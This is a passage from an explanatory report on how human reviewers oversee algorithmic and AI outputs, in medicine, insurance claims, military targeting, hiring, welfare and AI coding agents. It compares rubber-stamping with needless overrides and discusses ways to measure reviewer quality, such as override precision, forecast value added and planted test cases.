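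This is the best evidence of needless editing among the medical studies, though an average can hide useful corrections alongside harmful ones. The doctors knew they were in a study of oversight and may have felt they should contribute something. Because every draft needed approval, the experiment can't show whether the requirement itself increased editing. Editing does seem to help in some settings. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which answers to questions about eye disease scored highest for quality when they combined an expert's work with GPT-4's.

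None of these studies identifies self-justification as the motive for an edit. Clinicians have a simpler reason to change a note, since they sign it and may have to rely on it at the next appointment. They also have less need than the caseworker to prove that they contributed, because they examined the patient. Some may still want to show independence, since clinicians at Johns Hopkins thought less of a doctor who relied on AI. Guo and colleagues plan to interview clinicians about their reasons for editing, which could at least show whether they edit out of habit, because of local rules or because they worry about liability.

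### Errors that survive the review

Clinicians can edit an AI draft heavily and still miss important errors. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 doctors simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. About two-thirds of the errors remained in the replies the doctors sent, and 35 to 45 percent of the doctors sent each flawed draft unchanged. Only one doctor addressed the errors in all four drafts.

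Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three cases. Those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, according to NEJM Clinician. Unlike Agarwal's radiologists, who gave good advice too little weight, they relied too much on bad advice.

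Polished writing may make errors harder to notice. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, tested AI-written summaries of 100 hospital stays. Doctors in training edited a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of physician-written ones, but senior doctors found more errors in the AI's, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The lower editing rate therefore did not mean that the AI's drafts were better.

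How often this happens in daily practice is unclear. *From authoring to editing* points out that research on AI notes mostly measures time and workload, not whether clinicians catch mistakes. An editing rate can't show whether they do, since a doctor may move three headings and leave the wrong dose in place.

### Doctors who refuse insurance claims

A doctor employed by an insurer is more like the caseworker, because the whole job is reviewing other people's decisions. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers may use AI to help judge whether treatment is medically necessary, but software may not deny, delay or modify care on that basis. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. The law doesn't require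 the reviewer to disagree with the software at any particular rate.

Legislators were responding to reports of doctors who barely looked at the claims they refused. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that its review system speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and does not use AI. It added that the reviews happen after treatment and so don't deny anyone care. Patients sued in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed.

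In a separate lawsuit in Minnesota, families accuse UnitedHealth of using an algorithm called nH Predict to end payment for elderly patients' rehabilitation too early. They allege that more than 90 percent of appealed refusals are overturned, but they also say that very few patients appeal, so the figure leaves out most refusals. UnitedHealth says that the tool doesn't make coverage decisions and that its doctors follow Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but let those based on the patients' insurance contracts continue. Neither judge had decided whether the allegations were true.

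The alleged fault in both cases is overuse of software. The health news site STAT also reported in 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm predicted. Such a target would discourage all overrides, including needless ones. Insurers also have a financial reason to prefer that reviewers agree with the software, because overriding a recommended refusal commits the company to paying.

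California's law could lead insurers that fear being accused of rubber-stamping to welcome a few more approvals in their reviewers' records, and reviewers might supply them without finding any fault in the recommendations. The lawsuits can't show whether this happens, because they concern decisions made before the law took effect.

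## What does required human judgment do in military decisions?

The main military policies on human judgment require less checking of individual outputs than California requires of its health insurers, even though a patient can appeal an insurer's refusal and nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong target.

### What the rules require

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 (issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023), requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who picks the area, the time limit and the type of target might therefore satisfy the directive even if the weapon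 then finds its own targets. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but they review the weapon, not each target it selects.

Diplomats have spent more than a decade on similar wording under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to achieve this by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and by making sure that people could deactivate a weapon in time. The draft also asked states to guard against automation bias, but it did not ask them to guard against people intervening too much.

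The group adopted its final report in September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says the report describes lethal autonomous weapons as able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An operator needs a system to have some of these qualities to judge whether its output is wrong.

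States also disagree about what the wording commits them to. Turkey's delegate said that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct human control, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

The convention's review conference in November 2026 left the question open. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, and that opposition from the US, Russia and other military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

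In Washington, the most visible changes of 2026 concerned how the armed forces are organised. In a September speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). An internal memo then set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The wording of the policy was also under discussion. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

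Directive 3000.09 and the UN texts are human-in-the-loop mandates only where a state's own procedures require someone to approve each target. They don't count disagreement with the machine as proof of human judgment, so an operator who lets every attack go ahead could still comply. Operators therefore have less reason to intervene for show under these texts than caseworkers have under the data protection rules.

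### A minute to decide

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. It also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing.

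Ten days later another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended involving operators more.

The board's figures show how a crew can trust a very accurate system too much. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would have raised about eight false alarms, almost as many as the real missiles. Even if a crew correctly believed that the software rarely misidentified aircraft, it could still need to doubt any particular alarm.

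The Patriot crews overrode their systems too rarely, while the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification. Neither case shows that anyone acted to look useful. In both cases, the crews believed they were under attack and had very little time.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) examined reliance on AI under calmer conditions, in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system before giving a final answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, though this effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course on AI might therefore lead operators who had been wary of its advice to accept it even when it is wrong.

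The participants were members of the public, with no commanding officer watching and no lives at risk. The experiment shows that people's knowledge of AI is related to how they use its advice, but it did not test whether they reject advice to justify their role. It also has no bearing on mandates, since nobody had a duty to review the system's output.

### Brief checks in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on an Israeli system called Lavender. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army had approved its use after checking a sample and finding it about 90 percent accurate. They said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

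The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the relevant legal definitions.

If the officers' account is right, the check could do little about the system's errors. At 90 percent accuracy, ten of every 100 names would be wrong, and confirming that a target is male would catch only mistakes where the system had picked a woman. The military's description implies a much more thorough review. Outsiders can't tell which description fits most strikes, because neither the officers nor the military said how many targets reviewers rejected.

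One officer told Abraham that they had added no value as a human except as a stamp of approval. The imaginary caseworker feels much like this after 980 correct drafts, but the officer described saving time and getting through dozens of targets a day, not altering targets to seem more useful. Officers also spoke of pressure from above to produce more targets, which an unnecessary rejection would have worked against. A single anonymous account can't establish how reviewers generally behave, but it suggests that a reviewer who feels useless may speed up if superiors value speed.

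### Generals who direct small units

Senior officers sometimes intervene in small operations because they can watch them, and they did so before live video. In *Command in War* (1985), the historian Martin van Creveld describes company commanders in Vietnam who fought on the ground while a battalion commander circled above in a helicopter. More senior officers sometimes circled higher, and each could give instructions by radio.

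Drones let commanders watch from much further away. P. W. Singer collects several examples in *Tactical Generals* (2009). In one, a special operations captain was hunting an insurgent who had escaped a raid in Iraq. A brigadier general in Baghdad, four levels up the chain of command, was watching drone video and radioed orders about where to put individual soldiers. In another, a four-star general told Singer with pride about spending two hours watching a compound, ordering a strike on it and then choosing the size of the bomb.

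This is the nearest military counterpart to a reviewer who changes an output unnecessarily. The general in Baghdad had a captain to make such decisions but made some himself. However, Singer relies on interviews and anecdotes and doesn't count how often generals stepped in or how often it helped. Some of these orders may have been useful, since video from above can show a man on a roof whom the captain can't see, and a smaller bomb may spare the family next door. The generals were also changing people's decisions, not an AI system's, and no rule required them to review where each soldier stood.

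An obvious explanation for these interventions is that generals can watch the operation. Someone watching notices things they would do differently, and it must be hard to sit still while soldiers are in danger. Rank matters too, because a junior analyst looking at the same screen can't order a captain to move. Many generals were once good captains and may enjoy doing a job they know well. A general who expects to answer for civilian deaths has another reason to take over.

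Singer's cases can't separate these explanations, because the generals had the video, the authority and the responsibility together. The organisers of a training exercise could test them by giving some senior officers live video and others only written updates, and telling half of each group that a review board would examine the outcome. If the video made officers intervene more whether or not they expected a review, that would be evidence for the visibility explanation. To test for performative intervention, the organisers would also have to hide some officers' orders from their superiors, much as Almog hid some workers' switching.

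A human-in-the-loop rule from the same war suggests that a duty to review doesn't always lead senior people to change what they review. American air commanders needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for any strike they thought likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Rumsfeld had about as much rank and public accountability as a reviewer can have, but Michael Gordon reported in the *New York Times* in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all of them were approved.

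Human planners made these proposals, though they used software to estimate casualties. Commanders may also have held back strikes they expected Rumsfeld to refuse, or changed the plans before submitting them. In that case, the rule would have influenced decisions without producing any recorded overrides.

### Why an override may only look needless

A needless change in a benefits office might be a reworded sentence, but a military reviewer who changes an output usually delays a strike, picks a different target or calls the strike off. Each of these can matter even if the original output was right.

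A delay does little harm if the target is a parked vehicle that drones can keep watching, and it gives people time to notice a mistake. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. But if soldiers are under fire, a reviewer who asks for one more look at the video may leave them without help. Switching to a different target can also be risky, because staff may have spent days checking the original target and only minutes on its replacement.

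Calling off a strike will often be the right decision even though the target turns out to have been a militant. Suppose that wrongly striking a civilian is 19 times as bad as letting a militant go. By the break-even rule for overrides, the reviewer should then call off any strike with more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If the reviewer cancels 100 strikes, each with a 10 percent chance of being wrong, then on average 90 of the targets were militants and override precision is only 10 percent. But if letting one militant go counts as one unit of harm, the cancellations prevent 190 units and cause 90. An auditor who looked only at precision would wrongly criticise the reviewer for these decisions.

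The number 19 is invented, and for some targets wrongly holding fire is worse than wrongly firing. A Patriot crew that holds its fire against a real missile may die along with the people it was protecting. Holding fire against a suspected suicide bomber carries a similar risk. On 26 August 2021 a bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Three days later, American forces expecting another attack followed a white car by drone for hours and then struck it, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general, who reviewed the strike, blamed mistakes in carrying it out, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns.

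An officer who had called off that strike would have prevented a disaster but might never have been able to prove it. The car would have driven home, and colleagues might have kept believing that a bomber had escaped. Investigators can examine a strike that killed the wrong people, but often nobody learns who would have died in a cancelled strike. Even a military with complete records would therefore struggle to measure override precision.

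The public has far less information. The Patriot inquiries examined two fatal errors but not the occasions when crews held their fire. Abraham's sources gave an accuracy figure for the system but did not say how many targets were rejected, and Gordon counted approvals without an independent judgment of whether each was right. This is not enough to calculate override precision for even one weapon, so nobody outside the armed forces can say how many military overrides are needless, let alone how many overrides officers make just to be seen doing something.

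## When do reviewers approve everything instead?

Donald Rumsfeld approved every high-risk strike that commanders sent him, and officers in Gaza described checks that took about 20 seconds. More is known publicly about reviewers in civilian offices, and much of that evidence also suggests that, under an ordinary workload, they may approve nearly all of a system's outputs, whether or not they read them. If mandates usually lead to this, the errors that reviewers let through are a much bigger problem than needless changes.

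### Job applicants whose answers nobody reads

For a 2026 report, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, looked at how more than 30 employers used automated recruitment tools. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*. The tools scored each candidate's "fit" from written applications and skills tests. Employers generally told hiring managers to look at the scores on a dashboard and manually choose who went through to the next stage, and argued that this made the decision human. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. It concluded that, in practice, employers were making solely automated decisions.

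In the ICO's case study, the software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated even though a person clicked the button. Some candidates in a round can therefore get a real review while others get none.

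The manager has little reason to read the applications marked red. Colleagues will notice a bad hire, but hardly anyone will hear about a good candidate whose application the manager rejected without reading.

An overall override rate could hide this completely. Suppose 400 people apply, and the software recommends the 60 it marks green and rejects the 240 it marks red. The manager reads the 60 carefully and turns down 20, which is 5 percent of all applications and looks like a healthy override rate. But the manager overrides none of the red rejections. If the software scored 5 percent of those wrongly, 12 good candidates lose their chance.

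These employers had a legal reason to show that people were involved, and they responded by having managers click to approve results on a dashboard. The ICO doesn't describe any managers who turned down candidates marked green to look independent, but it was looking for missing review and didn't assess whether managers' changes were good. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and HR professionals in which 37 percent reported automating rejections entirely.

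### Poland's employment offices

The Polish offices where staff feared having to explain their changes are the best-documented case of reviewers who almost never override an algorithm. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) note in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that the profiling algorithm ran from 2014 to 2019, officially to support caseworkers' decisions. It placed each unemployed person in one of three profiles. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. About a third of all those profiled were placed in the third, which cut them off from most programmes. Nobody could appeal their profile.

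Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how staff produced the profiles. The algorithm scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from the office's files, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. In 2015 most took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds per question.

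Counsellors could change the resulting profile, but they had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. They changed 0.58 percent of profiles, and only 49.3 percent of counsellors had ever changed one. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, so at that rate a counsellor who profiled each of them once would have changed one or two profiles.

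Time pressure and fear of scrutiny both discouraged staff from making corrections. Even a two-minute justification would have added almost 40 percent to a five-minute interview. According to the Polish research quoted by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the trainer who warned staff against making corrections had helped design the tool, and said that staff who made them would "have to explain themselves".

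Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that Polish counsellors were reluctant to overrule an algorithm even though they were critical of it, so blind trust is a poor explanation for their reluctance. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that researchers have concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to over-rely on such systems and neglected the reviewer's circumstances. Policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all affected how the counsellors used their power to override the algorithm.

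The counsellors also had less visible ways to influence a profile. The list of reasons why someone might struggle to find work didn't include homelessness, so some counsellors chose "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The 2022 article describes how counsellors more widely worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. An auditor who saw only the 0.58 percent would conclude that the staff had almost no influence, even though their choice of answers affected everyone they interviewed. This wasn't necessarily good for those people, who couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked.

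### Reviewers avoid what they have to justify

The break-even rule for overrides can take account of the trouble of explaining a decision. As before, *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *c*₁ is the cost of leaving an error in place and *c*₂ is the cost of spoiling a right answer. Let *x* be the trouble of justifying an override minus the trouble of justifying an approval, on the same scale. The reviewer will then override when:

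*p* > (*c*₂ + *x*) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

If *c*₁ = *c*₂ = 1 and *x* = 0.8, the reviewer must be more than 90 percent sure that an output is wrong before changing it. If *x* is greater than *c*₁, the reviewer will approve even outputs they know are wrong. An office that demanded explanations only for approvals would make *x* negative. At *x* = −0.8, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and the reviewer will change many outputs that are probably right.

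The same dislike of paperwork could therefore cause either failure, though the Polish offices are evidence only of rubber-stamping. The case also lacks a comparison with offices where overrides needed no justification, so it can't show how much of the reluctance to override came from the rule and how much from the caseload.

### Useful overrides in Allegheny County

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also faced an obstacle to overriding an algorithm, but often overrode it. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a screener uses the caller's account and county records to judge whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has also given most such reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicts a high enough chance that a child will be removed from home, it labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff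 need a supervisor's approval to drop it. Allegheny County DHS (2024), the department in charge, maintains that screeners always have discretion over how to use the score.

A software fault let researchers test how screeners used the tool. The tool miscalculated some of its inputs, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and what they had done, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

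Screeners sent 66 percent of cases with the mandatory label for investigation and overrode the label in the rest. When the label was a mistake, the figure fell to 57 percent. Screeners were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those who should have had a higher score and about 30 percent of the others. After a visit, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

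These overrides were useful, and they don't look performative. Screeners investigated around 30 percent of the families with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of those whose correct score was that low. Screeners who added investigations to look busy would have had no reason to pick out the families the tool had underrated.

The label still affected which cases screeners investigated. Before the tool existed, they investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have received the label. Afterwards they investigated 71 percent, although the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45 percent. More than half of the mistaken labels also led to an investigation. Some of those families may have needed one anyway, because a wrong score doesn't mean that a child is safe.

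An extra approval step deterred American child welfare screeners much less than it deterred the Polish counsellors, perhaps partly because it added little work. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a process in which a supervisor makes the final decision on every report, so a screener who disagreed with the label took the case to someone who would see it anyway. The Polish counsellors had to write something extra for a distant ministry.

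Whether the overrides improved decisions also depends on what the county wanted to achieve. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted the outcomes it was trained on, such as a child's removal from home, better than the workers did. But workers were often trying to judge something else, such as whether the child was in danger now. One of them dismissed a ten-year-old prison sentence as irrelevant to the present, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by the same researchers. The gap between investigation rates for Black and white children was 9 percentage points under the workers' decisions and would have been 20 if the county had followed the tool alone.

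The tool also seems to have helped. Rittenhouse, in a study accepted for publication in May 2026, found that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities in both screening decisions and removals from home. This is compatible with Cheng's result, because Rittenhouse compared decisions made with and without the tool, whereas Cheng compared workers who used the tool with the tool on its own.

### Does required review make bad systems acceptable?

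Green surveyed 41 oversight policies in a paper last revised in 2022, and thinks such policies can do harm even when reviewers make no needless changes. The policies assume that people can judge an algorithm's outputs and correct its mistakes, but according to most research, they can't do this reliably. A review requirement therefore gives little protection. It also makes a flawed or controversial system easier to adopt, because an agency can promise that a person will check the results, then blame that person if something goes wrong. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their form of review works, before the public has its say.

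Regulators who treat frequent agreement as a sign of rubber-stamping can make this worse. An agency could keep its flawed system and ask reviewers to disagree more often, which would make its claim of human control more convincing even though reviewers had no more control than before.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' results are the best evidence against Green's pessimism, since they come from trained staff making real decisions. The researchers suggest several reasons why review worked. The screeners had access to the original records, where the information the tool had miscalculated was still correct, and had time to check them. They had also made these decisions for years without a score and knew how to read a case. The researchers didn't test these explanations experimentally, so they can't say which mattered most, and they wonder whether staff who join after the tool is introduced will do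 as well.

Green could accept all of this and still doubt that many agencies will pay for it. Hindi's *Green* (2025), a University of Michigan news item, quotes Green telling the *Financial Times* that human overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review. Organisations usually buy these systems to save labour, as the ICO says of recruitment tools, and an employer who reviews every red candidate properly loses much of that saving. The disagreement is therefore more about whether organisations will keep paying for the conditions that good review requires, as Allegheny County did, than about whether people can review well.

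### Approving an AI agent's next step

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps by running programs, editing files or sending messages, and their users may face dozens of requests for approval in an afternoon. Mitchell and colleagues collect reports of "approval fatigue", in which users approve one request after another and stop paying close attention. Users want the task finished but are also supposed to guard against the agent's mistakes, and each request interrupts their own work.

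Suppose an agent sends a reviewer 200 permission requests a day, and one in 1,000 is harmful. At 30 seconds per request, careful review takes an hour and 40 minutes a day and stops about one harmful action per working week. Approving everything is sensible if the worst the agent can do is delete a scratch file, but careful review is worth the time if the agent could delete a customer database.

Software developers take similar shortcuts with code that AI has written. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes the automated tests. Both assumptions save time and are often right. But developers who write less of the code become less familiar with it and find it hard to fix even simple faults. They may slowly lose the kind of experience that De-Arteaga and colleagues credit for the Allegheny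 screeners' success. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop: AI systems are trained on human feedback, so careless oversight could shape later models.

Someone who works alone with an agent has no audience, and so no reason to refuse a harmless request just to look attentive. But when a company requires a named employee to review AI-written code before it goes live, and colleagues can see the comments, a reviewer might object to the name of one variable and then approve the other 800 lines unread. Mitchell and colleagues present no evidence that reviewers do this, but the objection takes almost no effort and leaves a record that makes the reviewer look attentive.

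### Both failures in the same log

A few visible changes can make it safer for a reviewer to approve everything else. In the benefits office example, 20 of the 1,000 drafts each month are wrong. Reading a file properly takes ten minutes, and the caseworker has 50 hours, enough for 300 files. These contain six errors on average, and the caseworker fixes them all, then approves the other 700 drafts unread. Six changes look like too little for a month's work, so the caseworker also rewords 14 letters.

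The log now shows 20 overrides, but 14 of them were needless, and 14 of the system's 20 errors still went out to claimants. A manager who knew the error rate would be delighted, because the number of overrides matches the number of errors. The needless edits did little damage themselves, but they were harmful because they hid the fact that nobody had read most of the files.

The forecasting consultant's story about long meetings, in which managers changed the early items and waved the later ones through, follows the same pattern. There is better evidence that needless changes and missed errors occur together, but not that one is used to hide the other. The Finnish translation students unnecessarily changed thousands of words and still left errors in place. Tired, hurried or inexperienced people may do both without trying to fool anyone.

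### What makes each failure more likely

| Condition | Favours approving everything | Favours needless changes |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | More cases than the reviewer has time to read | Time to spare and few real errors to find |
| Explanations | Only overrides need a justification | Only approvals, or long runs of them, need one |
| Whether the truth comes out | Missed errors stay hidden | Spoiled answers stay hidden |
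| Belief about the AI | The reviewer thinks it is nearly always right | The reviewer or manager thinks it errs more often than it does |

The evidence is stronger for the left column than for the right. In the Polish offices and at the British employers, reviewers doing their regular jobs approved too readily under the conditions on the left. The evidence for the right column comes mainly from economic models, forecasters who had no legal duty to review, and Almog's freelancers.

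Whether reviewers approve or override may depend partly on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that studies of automation bias have mostly used diagnosis-like tasks, such as spotting a fault in a cockpit, where someone can in principle establish the right answer. Studies of algorithm aversion have mostly asked people to predict behaviour, where even the best system will often be wrong. Reviewers of predictions therefore see many failures, and each may seem to justify the next override. This may help explain why sales planners change so much, but it wouldn't explain why the Polish counsellors, who also reviewed predictions, changed almost nothing. Their paperwork and caseloads seem to have mattered more.

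An audience can reduce either failure or cause one. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to account for their decisions showed less automation bias, but an audience made Almog's freelancers reject good advice. A caseworker and a manager may also disagree about how good the AI is. A caseworker who trusts the system sees little point in reading every draft, but still needs to show some changes to a manager who expects frequent mistakes. The caseworker could then approve some drafts unread and make needless changes to others.

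## Which review designs avoid needless changes?

A manager who counts overrides would be pleased with the caseworker who fixed six errors, reworded 14 letters and approved 700 drafts unread. The manager would see the problem by also measuring override precision, the share of overrides that fix an error, and the number of errors left after review. The caseworker's precision was 30 percent, and 14 of the 20 errors remained. Rewording letters for show lowers precision, and approving files unread leaves more errors in place.

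Reviewers can easily manipulate either figure if a manager uses it alone. A reviewer who makes one change a year, to an obviously wrong output, has a precision of 100 percent. One who reverses every yes/no decision corrects all the system's errors but makes all its right answers wrong. A manager needs both figures and should give more weight to the one that measures the more harmful kind of mistake.

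Someone also has to check which changes were good. An assessor can do this by comparing the system's version with the final one, in random order, without knowing which is which. To find missed errors, the assessor has to decide a random sample of approved cases from scratch, and the sample must be large because errors are rare. If a sample of 50 approvals contains no errors, the assessor can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 6 percent of all approvals are wrong. If a sample of 300 contains none, that limit falls to about 1 percent.

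Current rules allow this kind of scoring. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests giving reviewers feedback on their accuracy, and the ICO's audit checklist *Human review* suggests using tools to detect errors that reviewers introduce.

### Comparing each forecast with the untouched one

Forecasters have a standard way to measure what a reviewer contributes. Forecast value added is the change in accuracy that results from one step of the forecasting process. To calculate it, a company keeps the software's forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales for each product and period. It also works out a naive forecast, which usually assumes that sales will be the same as last time. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, gives this example:

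| Step | Average error | Improvement on the naive forecast | Improvement on the software's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 50% | – | – |
| Software's forecast | 40% | 10 points | – |
| Final forecast, after managers' changes | 42% | 8 points | −2 points |

The managers may think they have helped because their forecast is better than the naive one, but the company would have done better to leave the software's forecast alone. Newell Rubbermaid, a maker of household goods, found much the same: its software improved on the naive forecast by 5 points, but staff overrides then reduced that gain by 2 points.

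Gilliland also describes how the mattress company Tempur-Pedic used the measure. The company had required its salespeople to adjust every statistical forecast. Eric Wilson, who ran the process, instead challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner" by improving on the computer's figures. According to Gilliland, this reduced frivolous adjustments that salespeople had made only because they had to.

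This is a rare account of a rule that led people to make needless changes, but Gilliland, who worked for a company that sells forecasting software, gives no figures for the drop. The rule was also stricter than a human-in-the-loop mandate because it required staff to change forecasts, not just review them. The salespeople may have been following the rule without caring whether they looked useful.

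In a contest like Wilson's, nobody can beat the computer by leaving its forecast alone, so a manager should treat a score of zero as respectable. A good score may also reflect luck rather than skill. A planner whose changes were as likely to hurt as to help would still improve at least 24 of 40 forecasts about 13 percent of the time.

The method also works only if the outcome becomes known. A company soon learns its sales, but an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. When the outcome stays unknown, independent experts have to judge the changes, and they may share the reviewer's prejudices.

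### Planting correct outputs as well as errors

An employer can test reviewers without waiting for outcomes by planting known errors among the outputs they check. The Dutch regulator and the ICO's checklist both suggest this and call it "mystery shopping". But if reviewers get credit only for the errors they catch, they can improve their scores by overriding more. The employer can prevent this by also planting outputs that experts have confirmed are right, and deducting a point when a reviewer changes one.

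Suppose a test contains 20 wrong outputs and 20 right ones. One reviewer corrects 16 errors and spoils one right answer, leaving 35 of the 40 cases correct. Another corrects 18 errors but spoils nine right answers, leaving 29 correct. A reviewer who either approves everything or overrides everything ends up with 20 correct.

In a test by Biro and colleagues, doctors left about two-thirds of the planted errors in their replies to patients, which shows that planting errors can reveal a lot about what reviewers miss. The test did not show whether regular testing would make doctors more careful or less inclined to change good drafts.

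Planting too many errors could even cause needless changes. Suppose 2 percent of real drafts are wrong, and an odd phrase is five times as common in wrong drafts as in right ones. A draft with that phrase has about a 9 percent chance of being wrong. If the employer plants enough errors to make 10 percent of all drafts wrong, and the phrase is as common in the planted errors as in the real ones, the chance rises to about 36 percent. A reviewer who learns to distrust the phrase will then change many real drafts that were right.

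Planting only a few errors avoids this but makes the results less reliable. A reviewer who normally catches 80 percent of errors will catch six or fewer of ten planted errors about 12 percent of the time, so an employer should combine several months' results before judging anyone. The employer must also make sure no planted decision reaches a real claimant.

### Asking for a reason

*Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (Goodwin, 2000) reports an experiment on three ways to help people use statistical forecasts better. One kept the statistical forecast unless the person explicitly asked to change it, and another required a recorded reason for any change. Both improved accuracy. Asking people for the size of their adjustment, instead of a new forecast, worked less well.

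These results seem to conflict with those from the Polish employment offices, where counsellors who had to justify changes made almost none. Justifying a change may have been more trouble for the counsellors, who were short of time and feared questions from the ministry. A request for a reason that takes ten seconds to answer may stop people from tinkering without stopping them from correcting errors they are sure about. Forecasters in Goodwin's experiment were also dealing with special events they could see coming, which made it easier to recognise when a change was needed.

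An office could therefore ask reviewers for one extra click before a change and the same short note for changes and approvals. Goodwin's experiment tested only reasons for changes, so it does not directly support asking for notes on approvals. An auditor can check for pasted-in notes by comparing a sample of notes with the files.

An organisation could easily collect reasons only for overrides. In its checklist, the ICO first asks organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. A later item, under a separate heading, covers logging review decisions and what the reviewer considered. A company that stopped at the first item would discourage overrides, as the Polish offices did.

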